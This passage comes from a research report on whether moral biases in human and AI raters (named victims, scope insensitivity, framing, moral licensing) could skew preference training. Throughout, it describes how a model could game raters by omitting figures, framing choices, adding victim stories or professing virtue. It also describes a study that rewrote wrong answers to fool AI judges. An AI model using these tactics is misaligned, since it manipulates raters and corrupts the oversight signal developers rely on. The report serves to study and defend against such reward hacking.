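In the standard example of scope insensitivity, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

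The study grew out of litigation over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon paid for the research and stood to gain if courts decided that surveys could not reliably put a price on harm to wildlife. That conflict of interest is a reason to look at what other researchers found.

*Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites a review of 59 studies that measured how much people would pay for things they may never use or see, such as distant forests. In 27 of the studies, people who heard about a larger benefit did not offer detectably more than people who heard about a smaller one. In the other 32 they did offer more, but the increase in payment may have been much smaller than the increase in benefit.

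In Chung's own experiment, participants were willing to pay clearly more to protect more forest. They watched a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon rainforest, on a tablet or in a virtual-reality headset, then stated what they would pay for a program protecting 20% of the forest and for one protecting 50%. Chung reports the results as elasticities, which give the percentage rise in payment for each 1% rise in the amount protected. An elasticity of 1 means that payments grow in proportion to the amount protected, and 0 means that they do not grow. Chung found 0.588 with virtual reality and 0.576 with video. At either elasticity, people would pay about 70% more for two and a half times as much forest. The elasticity for the birds is about 0.02.

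The difference in method may explain much of this gap. Chung's participants saw both programs, with a satellite view zoomed to show the area each would protect. The people asked about birds saw one number and had nothing to compare it with. Chung lists several reasons why it is hard to value a number on its own. People may picture the same typical scene, such as a single stretch of forest, whatever the quantity, or they may be paying for the good feeling of contributing, which a small program can provide as well as a large one.

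When the victims were human, participants also gave almost no weight to how many needed help. Majumder and colleagues' participants offered about as much for one sick child as for eight, and Hart and colleagues' participants pledged about as much for one girl as for girls across Kenya. These results count against the identifiable victim effect.

### A story, the data or both

Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, showed each of 460 participants one of three roughly five-and-a-half-minute videos on hunger and displacement in Somalia. One video told the stories of individual Somalis with photographs, one used charts and maps, and one alternated between the two. Participants could then give away any part of a real $2 bonus.

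The human stories drew an average of $1.02, the data $0.86 and the mixture $0.75. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant, so the comparison closest to the identifiable victim effect, stories against data, was inconclusive. The study had fewer participants than the 528 its designers had planned.

The mixture's low result is a concern for answers to the $10,000 question that put the figures beside the child's story. Small and colleagues also found that adding figures reduced gifts to Rokia. If raters responded as these donors did, training would push a model to leave the figures out. But the mixed video switched between people and charts several times, and Lee-Robbins and Adar suggest that viewers may have found it less coherent. A written answer can combine the story and figures more smoothly.

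### From donors to raters

Donors decide how much of their own money to give, and someone with $5 cannot give eight times as much to eight children as to one. Raters, by contrast, judge an answer and give up nothing.

Some of these experiments collected ratings as well as donations, and the ratings often differed less between groups than the donations did. In the first Rokia experiment, participants rated how upsetting the situation was, how sympathetic they felt and how appropriate it was to give. None of these ratings differed significantly between the appeals, even though the donations did. In the Somalia experiment, the type of video had no clear overall effect on any of the five feelings that participants rated. A bias that affects donations may therefore affect ratings less, although neither experiment asked participants to rate an answer.

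Focusing on one victim can also reduce support, depending on the question. Hart and colleagues describe earlier research in which Americans supported welfare policies more after seeing statistics on poverty than after reading one poor person's story. A story can lead people to hold the individual responsible. Hart and colleagues did not find this reversal in their own experiments. *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* reports that identifying a victim can have a negative effect in some moral decisions. A model that learned to add a named victim to every answer might therefore lose approval on some topics.

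Raters' working conditions matter too. Professional annotators are given long instructions, which may encourage the deliberate thinking that reduced gifts to Rokia, while users who click thumbs-up have no such instructions. Most donors in these experiments saw only one appeal, whereas annotators usually compare two answers.

These experiments support a reasonable estimate of between 0 and 0.10 for the average d of the identifiable victim effect. At that size, naming a victim would by itself make an answer win between 50% and 53% of comparisons with equally good answers. A model could rely more on scope insensitivity, at least when raters see only one number or none. Scope insensitivity reduces the penalty for leaving out the numbers, though it doesn't add to the appeal of the story answer. A rater who barely distinguishes one child from eight will see little difference in quality between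 an answer that helps one and an answer that helps eight.

The two biases could matter more together than either does alone. In the previous section's calculation, a d of 0.10 gave the story answer only 0.2% of outputs when raters recognized that the other answer was better by 0.5. If scope insensitivity kept raters from noticing that difference, the same d would give the story answer 26%.

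## Experiments on people: wording and moral credit

Rewording a choice can change people's moral judgments even when the facts stay the same. The evidence for this framing effect is stronger than the evidence that people respond more to a single named victim, although the effect is smaller than the most famous experiment suggests. The evidence for moral licensing is weaker. Researchers have struggled to confirm that people behave worse after doing good, but a few studies have found that people readily excuse bad behavior by someone else who has done good. This is closer to what a rater does, which is judge others' behavior.

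### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

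| Wording | Chose the certain program | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explain it with prospect theory, in which people treat outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each additional life gained or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain then has a felt value of about 14, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a felt value of about 8, so people prefer the certain program. In the other version, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of about 16, so people prefer the gamble.

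An AI model advising on this choice could therefore make either program more popular without stating anything false.

Frames can also work by hiding part of a risk. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problems, most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The researchers then described the same odds in two stages: there was a 10% chance that a dangerous virus was present, and if it was, one program would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. People now preferred the second program, as if they had ignored the first stage and were trying to avoid certain deaths.

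### How large the effect is

The gap between 72% and 22% corresponds to a d of about 1.2, which is very large. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have often repeated the disease problem and found the same pattern. The paper combines 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to test whether the effect extends to other moral questions. Each experiment described the same options in positive terms, such as lives saved, or in negative terms, such as lives lost. The average d was 0.50 when separate groups saw the two wordings, and it fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

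The corrected figure is still more than twice 0.10, the upper estimate for a named victim. It is large enough to matter in preference training when two answers are about equally good.

A developer cannot work out from an average of this kind how many raters are open to framing. In an earlier meta-analysis, Demaree-Cotton inferred from the difference between two groups that wording leaves about 80% of moral intuitions unchanged. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference. Suppose 50% of people approve of an act under one wording and 30% under the other. Perhaps 20% of people would change their minds. But it is also possible that 45% would approve only under the first wording and 25% only under the second. Then 70% would change their minds, and the groups would still differ by 20 points.

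Showing each person both wordings would settle the question, but only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis contributed results from experiments that did this. McDonald and colleagues analyzed those results separately, so the 0.22 figure applies to people who saw only one wording. A user who clicks thumbs-up under a single answer similarly sees only one wording. An annotator comparing two drafts has a better chance of noticing that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe identical programs, but only if the drafts use different wordings.

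### Killing, saving and letting die

The meta-analysis also covered trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one. A writer can describe diverting the trolley as saving five people or as killing one, and doing nothing as letting five die or as refusing to kill. If the reader already knows what will happen to all six people, these phrases add no facts about the outcome.

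However, many people think that killing is worse than letting die, so a study of wording has to change how an act is described without changing the act. If a bystander pushes a man onto the track in one version and fails to warn him in the other, people may judge the two differently for a reason they would defend. McDonald and colleagues excluded experiments that changed the facts, for example by varying the number of workers on the track. The same caution applies to AI answers, since a rater who marks down an answer for calling a deliberate killing "allowing a death" is objecting to an inaccurate description.

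*The affect of negativity* (2021) reports two studies that compared people reading in their native language with people reading in a foreign one. Framing effects were equally large in both languages, but responses to the footbridge dilemma differed. People reading in a foreign language more often chose to push a man into the path of a trolley when that was the only way to stop it and save a larger number of people. If annotators respond in the same way, those working in a second language might reward different moral advice from those working in their first.

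People also judge the same scenarios differently depending on which they read first. McDonald and colleagues note that several studies have found this, beginning with one by Petrinovich and O'Neill in 1996. An annotator who rates dozens of answers in a row could be influenced by this order effect even if every answer is neutrally worded.

### What a frame can tell the reader

Critics of framing research object that two statements with the same literal meaning can still convey different information. A surgeon who mentions that nine in ten patients survive probably favors the operation, and one who mentions that one in ten die may be advising against it. A patient who knows less than the surgeon has good reason to take that into account. The same objection applies to the disease problem, where "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. That reading leaves some hope for the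 other 400, but "400 people will die" does not. Someone who reads the sentences this way has a sensible reason to like the certain program more in the first version.

McDonald and colleagues acknowledge this debate and reply that an effect of truly equivalent frames would still show that moral judgment is unreliable. They required the two versions in each experiment to have the same expected value. This rules out a difference in the stated facts, but not in what the wording suggests about the speaker's opinion. Some of the 0.22 effect may therefore come from people who reasonably took that suggestion into account.

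The objection is weaker when a rater judges an AI answer that states its recommendation openly, because the rater doesn't need to guess the model's opinion from its wording. A fair experiment would use answers that recommend the same program, state what happens to all 600 people, and differ only in emphasis. If ratings still differed, raters would find the difference hard to defend.

Tversky and Kahneman's work on money gives some idea of what raters might say on reflection. They asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Nearly three-quarters took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing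 $750, and so is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When another 86 people saw the combined figures, all of them chose the better pair. By the test of disowning, this is about as clear as a case of bias can be, because the framing hid a plain comparison. Moral choices seldom have an option that is better in every respect, so raters would agree less completely.

### Fundraising appeals

Outside the laboratory, appeals that are worded differently usually describe different situations too. Kim and Hemphill (2025), in *The Effects of Moral Framing on Online Fundraising Outcomes*, studied 14,088 American campaigns from 2022 on the fundraising site GoFundMe. They used a program to score each appeal's language on three scales, from harm to care, from unfairness to fairness and from betrayal to loyalty. They then tested whether these scores were linked to donations, controlling for the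 appeal's length, general tone, number of photographs and amount requested.

The links were strongest for emergency appeals, which received more donations and comments when they stressed harm or unfairness, or used more words about family, community and belonging. In the regression estimates, a one-standard-deviation shift toward unfairness went with roughly a quarter more donations to an emergency campaign, while the same shift toward harm went with only about 3% more. Animal campaigns received more donations when they used the language of care than when they used the language of harm.

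Kim and Hemphill also report that memorial campaigns stressing unfairness received smaller average gifts. This finding is shaky because the coefficient behind it measures how memorial campaigns differ from animal campaigns, and the combined estimate for memorial campaigns is close to zero.

These figures don't show that the wording caused the donations. One appeal that scored toward harm was for a pet rabbit that a neighbor's cat had bitten. The rabbit's owner could hardly have explained the problem in gentler terms, and donors may have been responding to the injury rather than the wording. Similarly, people who write about their community may have more friends to ask for donations. Kim and Hemphill had little information about the fundraisers themselves and say that richer data would let researchers compare similar campaigns and better judge cause and effect.

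The study is still useful for choosing what to test, because it covers real gifts and shows that the same kind of language can be associated with more donations for one cause and fewer for another. Preference training doesn't distinguish causes from correlations either. A writing assistant trained on donation totals could learn to stress injustice in every emergency appeal, even if doing so had never increased donations.

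### Hiring after a good deed

Research on moral licensing began with experiments on prejudice. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of three studies that Monin and Miller published in 2001. Participants judged five statements about women. Some saw blatantly sexist versions, such as the claim that most women are better off at home with the children. Others saw milder versions about "some women", which were harder to reject. Everyone then read about a cement company that needed an aggressive negotiator to visit building sites, and indicated whether the job suited a man or a woman better. Men who had seen the blatant statements expressed a stronger preference for a man (d = 0.87). The difference was negligible among women.

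The second study gave people a more active way to show that they were unprejudiced. Participants picked one of five job applicants. The strongest was a White woman, a Black man or a White man, depending on the group, and the other four were always White men. Participants then considered a second vacancy, either the cement job or a position in a workplace hostile to Black people. Those whose first task had included an outstanding woman or Black man were more willing to say that the second job suited a man or a White person.

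Psychologists have two explanations. On the credentials account, a good record changes how a later act looks, so preferring a man for the cement job seems like realism instead of sexism. On the credits account, the later act still looks wrong, but the person has earned some room to misbehave, as a traveler might buy carbon offsets before a flight. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, leave open which account is right and whether people license themselves to protect their reputation or their self-image.

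### The dispute over size

Blanken and colleagues (2015) combined 91 results and found an average licensing effect of d = 0.31. Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalyzed this literature in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, using two corrections for that bias. The first uses the relationship between a study's precision and its result to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and it gave −0.05, or no licensing. The second models how much more likely significant results are to be published, and it gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

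Another objection, raised by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, is that Blanken and colleagues included only experiments in which researchers had predicted licensing. Many experiments with the same structure were designed to find the opposite, called moral consistency, in which one good deed leads to another. Ferguson and colleagues combined both kinds in 2024, with 217 results from 31,242 people. Licensing appeared reliably only when researchers measured bad behavior, such as cheating (g = 0.25, where g is d with a small correction for sample size). People who had first agreed to a small request for help or charity became more likely to agree to a larger one, an effect of 0.44 in the direction of consistency.

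Direct replications of the hiring studies have largely failed. A multi-laboratory project repeated the first study and found a d of about 0.14, roughly a sixth of the effect originally reported for men. Xiao and colleagues repeated the second with 932 Americans. The chance to pick an outstanding Black applicant barely changed later preferences between Black and White workers (d between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants were counted). The chance to pick an outstanding woman made people less inclined to prefer a man for the cement job (d between −0.38 and −0.50), a sizable effect in the opposite direction to the original.

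In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues drew studies at random from the literature to address the possible criticism that replicators choose weak targets. Students in a doctoral seminar repeated the studies with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% consistency and 72% neither. The original studies were too small to be informative, with a median chance of only 11% of detecting effects of the size found in the replications.

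### Whether anyone is watching

The audit used only studies that could run online, where participants usually sit alone, and this may matter a great deal. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) sorted 115 experiments with 21,770 participants by whether other people could see what participants did. The average licensing effect was g = 0.65 when someone was watching and 0.13 when nobody was. After a correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01.

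Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. A person who has shown others that she is decent can have a small lapse without losing their good opinion, but a good deed that nobody saw doesn't protect her in this way. That would explain both the striking early results and the later failures online.

However, the evidence for the larger figure is thin. It comes from 11 results and 546 people, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The experiments were not randomly assigned to the watched and unwatched categories, so they may also have differed in other ways. The figure for unwatched participants is more relevant to an annotator or user working alone at a screen, and it gives little reason to expect licensing.

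### From a person's own conduct to a model's answer

In each of these experiments, the person who did the good deed was also the person who might misbehave afterwards. The experiments therefore don't cover rating, where a person judges an answer that a model wrote. Moral licensing could affect the rating in two ways, which need different evidence.

A model could praise the rater's own virtue. For example, a user who has spent a year raising money for malaria nets might ask whether she may keep a few hundred dollars of the donations for her trouble. If the answer dwells on her generosity before agreeing, she might feel more comfortable with the idea, and so be more likely to approve of the answer, than if it simply agreed. This can work only when the rater is the person being advised, because a paid annotator who reads the conversation later has not been praised.

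Research on self-licensing offers little support for this route. The corrected effect is about zero without an audience, and a private conversation with a chat model has no human audience. The researchers did not test whether people treat a chat model as an audience. Praise might also encourage consistency, so a user who has just been told she is generous might prefer the answer that tells her to hand over the money.

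Some indirect evidence points toward leniency. *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (2024) reports experiments in which people who saw someone praised for moral behavior inferred that the behavior was less common and less of a duty. A user praised for passing on the donations might likewise conclude that doing so was optional. But the participants were judging local norms and other people's conduct, not deciding what they themselves could get away with.

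Compliments may also please users or make them more confident, either of which would raise ratings without any licensing. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing praise for a user's generosity with equally warm praise for something irrelevant, such as her writing. If licensing is the cause, only the praise for generosity should make her more favorable to doubtful advice.

### Excusing someone else

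The other possibility is that a model's display of virtue makes raters more lenient toward it. An answer might begin with a careful statement about the worth of every child's life, and the rater might then be more forgiving when the answer leaves out how many children the nets would save. Here the rater is an observer excusing the model, and no one else needs to be watching.

Experiments on observers have produced much larger effects than those on self-licensing. In *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* (2022), 355 students at Peking University read about Li, who had hacked into other players' accounts in an online game and given some of them away to friends. Half of the students first read that Li had run online campaigns that raised nearly 800,000 yuan for earthquake victims. On a seven-point scale of condemnation, these students averaged 4.75, compared with 5.85 among those who read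 only about the hacking (d = 1.41). A second experiment with 170 students found a similar gap.

If a display of virtue helped an AI answer as much, that answer would win about 84% of comparisons with an equally good one. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because the scale included questions about Li's character, such as how moral Li was, and raising money for earthquake victims is relevant to that. But the researchers report the same pattern for the questions about the act alone, which is harder to justify. The comparison group read no story before the hacking, so we can't separate the effect of a good deed from the effect of knowing anything more about Li. The students did not excuse the hacking altogether, since their average stayed above the middle of the scale, and this fits the credits account better than the credentials account.

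The effect of good deeds also depends on whether the misconduct is blatant or ambiguous. Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, found that observers excused a blatant wrong only when the earlier good deeds were in a different area. A man who had fought teenage drug use got some leniency for sexual harassment, but a man who had fought sexual harassment did not, because he looked like a hypocrite. When the wrong was ambiguous, good deeds in either area helped, and those in the same area also made observers less likely to see the behavior as harassment.

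If this pattern holds for AI answers, professing honesty would not protect an answer that contains an obvious lie, and might lower its rating. But it could protect an answer that quietly omits something. A rater who has just read a warm statement about every child's worth may assume the missing figures were left out for tact. Raters are already least able to catch omissions, so leniency would do the most damage there.

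Wang and Chan (2019), in *Will You Forgive Your Supervisor's Wrongdoings?*, asked 455 workers in Beijing to imagine a boss who had behaved ethically or less ethically in the past and then became abusive. The workers were more tolerant of the ethical boss, and more inclined to blame the abuse on the organization or on themselves. The effect was stronger when the boss's earlier conduct seemed to come from inner conviction instead of outside pressure. The study did not include a boss with an unknown record, so some of the difference may reflect extra harshness toward the less ethical boss.

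A model's moral language may look less sincere than a boss's good conduct. Raters may know that a company trained the model to write this way. The model also gives up nothing by writing a sentence about caring for children, whereas Li had at least raised the money. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* proposes that people see hypocrisy whenever someone enjoys a moral benefit they have not earned. By that standard, an answer that advertises the model's compassion could easily annoy a rater.

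People make moral judgments about chatbots based on past conduct. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that reading about a chatbot's immoral behavior made participants think worse of chatbot assistants in general. Wrongdoing by a particular AI lowered their opinion of all AIs, but wrongdoing by a particular human did not affect their opinion of all humans. The experiments tested only bad behavior. If good behavior has the opposite effect, a model could benefit from the good record of similar models as well as from the virtue in its own answer.

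## Experiments on AI raters: do they share the biases?

Language models differ in how far they share human moral biases. In the largest experiment, some models favored a named victim far more strongly than people do, while others gave more to statistical victims. The evidence on how wording affects models is harder to interpret, and the one test of moral licensing found almost no effect. Most of these experiments asked models to donate money or resolve dilemmas, so they are only indirect evidence about how models score answers.

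Whether AI raters share human biases matters because models now do much of the rating. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes wide use of AI judges to build benchmarks, select training data and compare models. An appeal that fails on human annotators could still work on an AI judge. If a developer uses the same judge for every comparison, the judge's bias will push all the training data in one direction.

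### Models as donors

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports ten experiments with 16 models and 51,955 trials. Most of the experiments adapted the Rokia study. A model read an appeal about either one child or mass hunger, then chose how much of an imaginary $5 to donate, in whole dollars.

In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the statistical victims, a d of 0.22. That is about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley found in people. For individual models, d ranged from 1.56 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to −0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which gave more to the statistical victims. Two models gave the full $5 every time, so they could not show a preference.

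The models differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. If we count each model's d as a single observation, the mean is 0.37, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.79, so a typical model might have no bias, even though several individual models clearly do. Running more trials on the same models would not settle this, because a model tends to give the same reply each time. Nearly all the model averages at each setting are exact multiples of 20 cents, as we would expect if each model always gave the same reply to each of the five versions of an appeal.

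Some results also reversed when Raiyan changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The table shows d for six of the models.

| Model | Temperature 0 (almost no randomness) | Temperature 0.7 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.39 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 2.73 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.68 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
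| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | −0.53 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | −1.57 | −0.85 |

Across all the models, d was 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at temperature 0.7. The extreme result for Kimi K2.5 comes from just 35 trials, compared with 130 for most models.

The experiments also inherited the flaw that Hart and colleagues found in the original letters. Only Rokia's letter explains what a donation would do, so a model that gives her more may be responding to the clearer request. In nine of the ten experiments, the instructions also told the model that it was a participant in a behavioral economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model might follow that instruction by imitating a bias it has read about, and the models correctly described the identifiable victim effect almost 95% of the time when asked.

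### What instruction tuning changed

Meta released Llama 3 70B both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as a version tuned to follow instructions and please users. The identifiable victim effect was larger in the tuned version (d = 1.38) than in the base model (d = 0.47). Raiyan takes this as evidence that preference training amplifies the effect.

The gap in dollars grew much less. The base model gave $3.11 to the child and $2.25 to the statistical victims, a gap of 86 cents. The tuned model gave $5.00 and $4.01, a gap of 99 cents. The d nearly tripled mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less. The $5 limit may also have hidden a larger gap, since the tuned model always gave the child the maximum.

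Effect sizes for models aren't directly comparable with those for people. In human experiments, d measures an effect against the differences between individuals. For a single model, it measures the effect against the variation in that model's own answers, which can be very small. The d of 0.22 for all 16 models together also reflects how much the models differ from one another. So although d was 0.10 in people, 0.22 doesn't mean that the models' preference is twice as strong.

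Consistency still matters for preference training, because a judge with a slight but steady preference will repeatedly pick the same kind of answer. If the Llama results carried over to rating, then by the conversion used earlier in this report, the base model would give the higher score to an answer with a named victim 63% of the time, and the tuned model 84%. These figures are rough, because the conversion assumes a bell curve and scores stuck at a maximum do not follow one.

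The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference training because, as Raiyan acknowledges, base and tuned models may differ in their training data and in other ways. The evidence for amplification comes from only one pair of models. The smaller Llama 3 8B couldn't be used as a second test, because its tuned version always gave $5 and its base version often failed to answer in a usable format.

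### Step-by-step reasoning

Developers often ask an AI judge to reason before it gives a score, in the hope of a more careful verdict. Raiyan compared four sets of instructions:

| Instruction | Gift to the child | Gift to statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Standard step-by-step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
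| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan suggests that each step of the standard reasoning builds on the sympathy in the step before, but did not examine the models' reasoning to check. The wording of the instruction, which was to consider the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money, suggests another explanation. Rokia's letter directly describes the impact of a donation, while the statistical letter contains little information a model could use.

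With the last instruction, the models gave more to both causes, and the increase was larger for the statistical victims, which removed the gap. Small and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who deliberated gave less to the child. For AI judges, then, what a model is told to think about may matter more than whether it reasons at all.

### Teaching models about the bias

Raiyan also gave models the lesson that had cut people's gifts to Rokia by half. It didn't change what the models gave the identified child, but it reduced their gifts to statistical victims by 18 cents, widening the gap from 36 cents to 54. A blunter message, that people "irrationally" favor identifiable victims and that the model should be consistent, still left a bias of d = 0.27.

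The paper's summary table of remedies misleadingly lists bias education as shrinking the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, although the experiment found a wider gap with the lesson. The two numbers appear to measure different things, since 0.35 matches the gap in dollars without the lesson and 0.19 matches the effect size (d) for the drop in gifts to statistical victims.

A similar mix-up affects the table's claim that arithmetic problems cut the effect from 0.51 to 0.08. In the experiment, 0.51 was the difference between gifts to the child after a task about feelings ($3.35) and after arithmetic ($2.84), not the size of the preference for an identified victim. Arithmetic led to smaller gifts to the child than the feelings task, but a developer can't use the table to estimate how much bias arithmetic would remove.

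### Two appeals side by side

Many AI judges compare two answers at once, so Raiyan's test of joint evaluation is especially relevant. When models saw one appeal at a time, they gave $2.94 to the child and $2.78 to the statistical victims. In separate trials, the same models saw both appeals and divided $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the food crisis and themselves, giving Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28.

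The paper concludes that joint evaluation halves the effect, from a d of 0.14 to 0.07. But the 0.07 comes from comparing trials that showed only the child's appeal with trials that showed both, so it doesn't measure a preference between the two causes. In the direct choice, models gave Rokia nearly twice as much as the fund, a much larger gap than when they saw the appeals separately. By contrast, Raiyan cites an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people's preference for a single victim reversed when they saw both options.

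This result is a reason to doubt that showing an AI judge two answers together will protect against the bias. But donating isn't a full test of judging, because a donor can split the money, while a judge usually has to pick one answer.

### One victim, eight or three million

In some experiments, models' donations also did not increase with the number of victims. When the appeals told each child's story in full, models gave an average of $3.60 to one sick child and $3.59 to eight. With no identifying details, they gave $3.33 to one child and $3.13 to eight. The $5 limit prevented gifts from growing in proportion to the number of children, but most models could have given more and did not.

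In another experiment, the average gift fell from $3.29 for one hungry child to $2.38 for three million. Part of the drop may come from identification, because only the appeal for one child gave a name and age. Adding a comparison, such as enough children to fill a football stadium, raised gifts at the largest numbers but did not remove the decline.

A name by itself did little to increase gifts. Adding a child's age to a bare description raised gifts by 38 cents, but adding her sex, name and hometown lowered them to $3.27. A full life story raised them to $3.62. If AI judges respond similarly, checking answers only for names would miss most of what affects their ratings.

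Numbers had more effect on models' choices when one number had to be weighed directly against another. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models dilemmas in which an action would save some people and sacrifice others. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemmas were presented as text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio improved. Llama 3.2 90B, for example, chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best.

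When the dilemma came as a picture of the scene with the description written on it, the same model acted 30% to 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA, another open model, went from rarely acting in text to almost always acting with pictures, whatever the numbers. The models could transcribe the writing in the pictures accurately, so misreading was not the cause. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent across the two formats, so the failure is not inevitable.

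The difference between the donation and dilemma experiments resembles the pattern in people, who respond more to quantities they can compare. An AI judge might therefore detect that an answer helps one child instead of two if it is shown both numbers, but miss the difference if the answer leaves one out.

Even at the best ratio, Llama refused to act in about 40% of the text dilemmas. This could reflect a principled objection to sacrificing anyone, or omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that models have this bias more strongly than people. Omission bias is not one of the four biases in this report, but a model could exploit it in a similar way, by recommending inaction to a judge that prefers it.

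### Should and should not

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether adding the word "not" changes a model's view of an act. The researchers gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that he should rob the store, or with a proposal that he should not. Agreeing that he should, or disagreeing that he should not, counted as endorsing the robbery. The table shows the endorsement rates across all 14 dilemmas.

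| Models | "Should" | "Should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 77% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models rejected about three-quarters of the proposals, whether the wording was "should" or "should not". They agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals. This suggests that the jump for these models isn't a moral reversal. They may have ignored the "not", or they may tend to disagree with any proposal.

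Disagreeing with a ban is also weaker than endorsing the act. Human annotators read a sample of 198 responses and found that 39 of the 102 that had been counted as endorsements were not endorsements. By the annotators' coding, models supported the act in an estimated 34% of cases under "should" and 26% under "should not". The wording still makes a difference, but a far smaller one than in the first row of the table.

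Reasoning cut the largest gap between wordings, including two more complicated versions, from 47 percentage points to 20 for xAI's Grok 4.1. Failing to process "not" is closer to a reading error than to what happens in the disease problem, where people understand both versions and still choose differently. So the study doesn't show whether an AI judge would prefer an answer phrased in terms of lives saved over one phrased in terms of deaths.

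Elkins and Chun also asked GPT-4o mini to sort the same responses into the annotators' categories. It matched the annotators 81% of the time but never used the labels for uncertainty or refusal. An AI judge that did the same could treat a careful "it depends" as taking a side, which would put an honest answer to a hard moral question at a disadvantage.

### Reward models and the way a question is asked

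Reward models are harder to question because they produce only a score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) therefore had ten public reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then repeated the test for the best and worst thing ever.

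When the question was about the best thing, the scores differed more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. When it was about the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues compare this to people looking at a vacation's attractions when choosing it and its drawbacks when canceling it.

This only loosely resembles moral framing. Questions about the "best" and "worst" have different right answers, so the scores should change. A one-word answer also contains no facts to present in two ways. A closer test would have reward models score the paired answers proposed in the previous section for the disease problem.

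The study did find that reward models can have strong biases that people lack. Users of a ranking website placed "Black people" around 200th among more than 7,000 people, things and ideas. The reward models placed the phrase around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to avoid terms that often appear in harmful text. An answer could therefore lose reward for naming the group a victim belongs to, even if human raters would not object.

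### Moral credit and virtuous victims

*BIASSCOPE* is the only one of these studies to test moral licensing in AI judges. Lai and colleagues automated the search for biases with a helper model, which examined a judge's mistakes and named the bias that might explain each one. The helper model then rewrote the wrong answers to a set of test questions to exploit that bias, without changing their conclusions. If the judge chose wrong answers more often after the rewrite, they added the bias to their list.

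Moral licensing was on the list for several judges. In one case, the judge preferred an answer that explained how to create fake news and included ethical warnings. This looks like the leniency toward other people's misconduct described in the previous section, with the judge excusing the instructions because of the warnings. But the helper model assigned the label, and the judge may simply have liked the detail.

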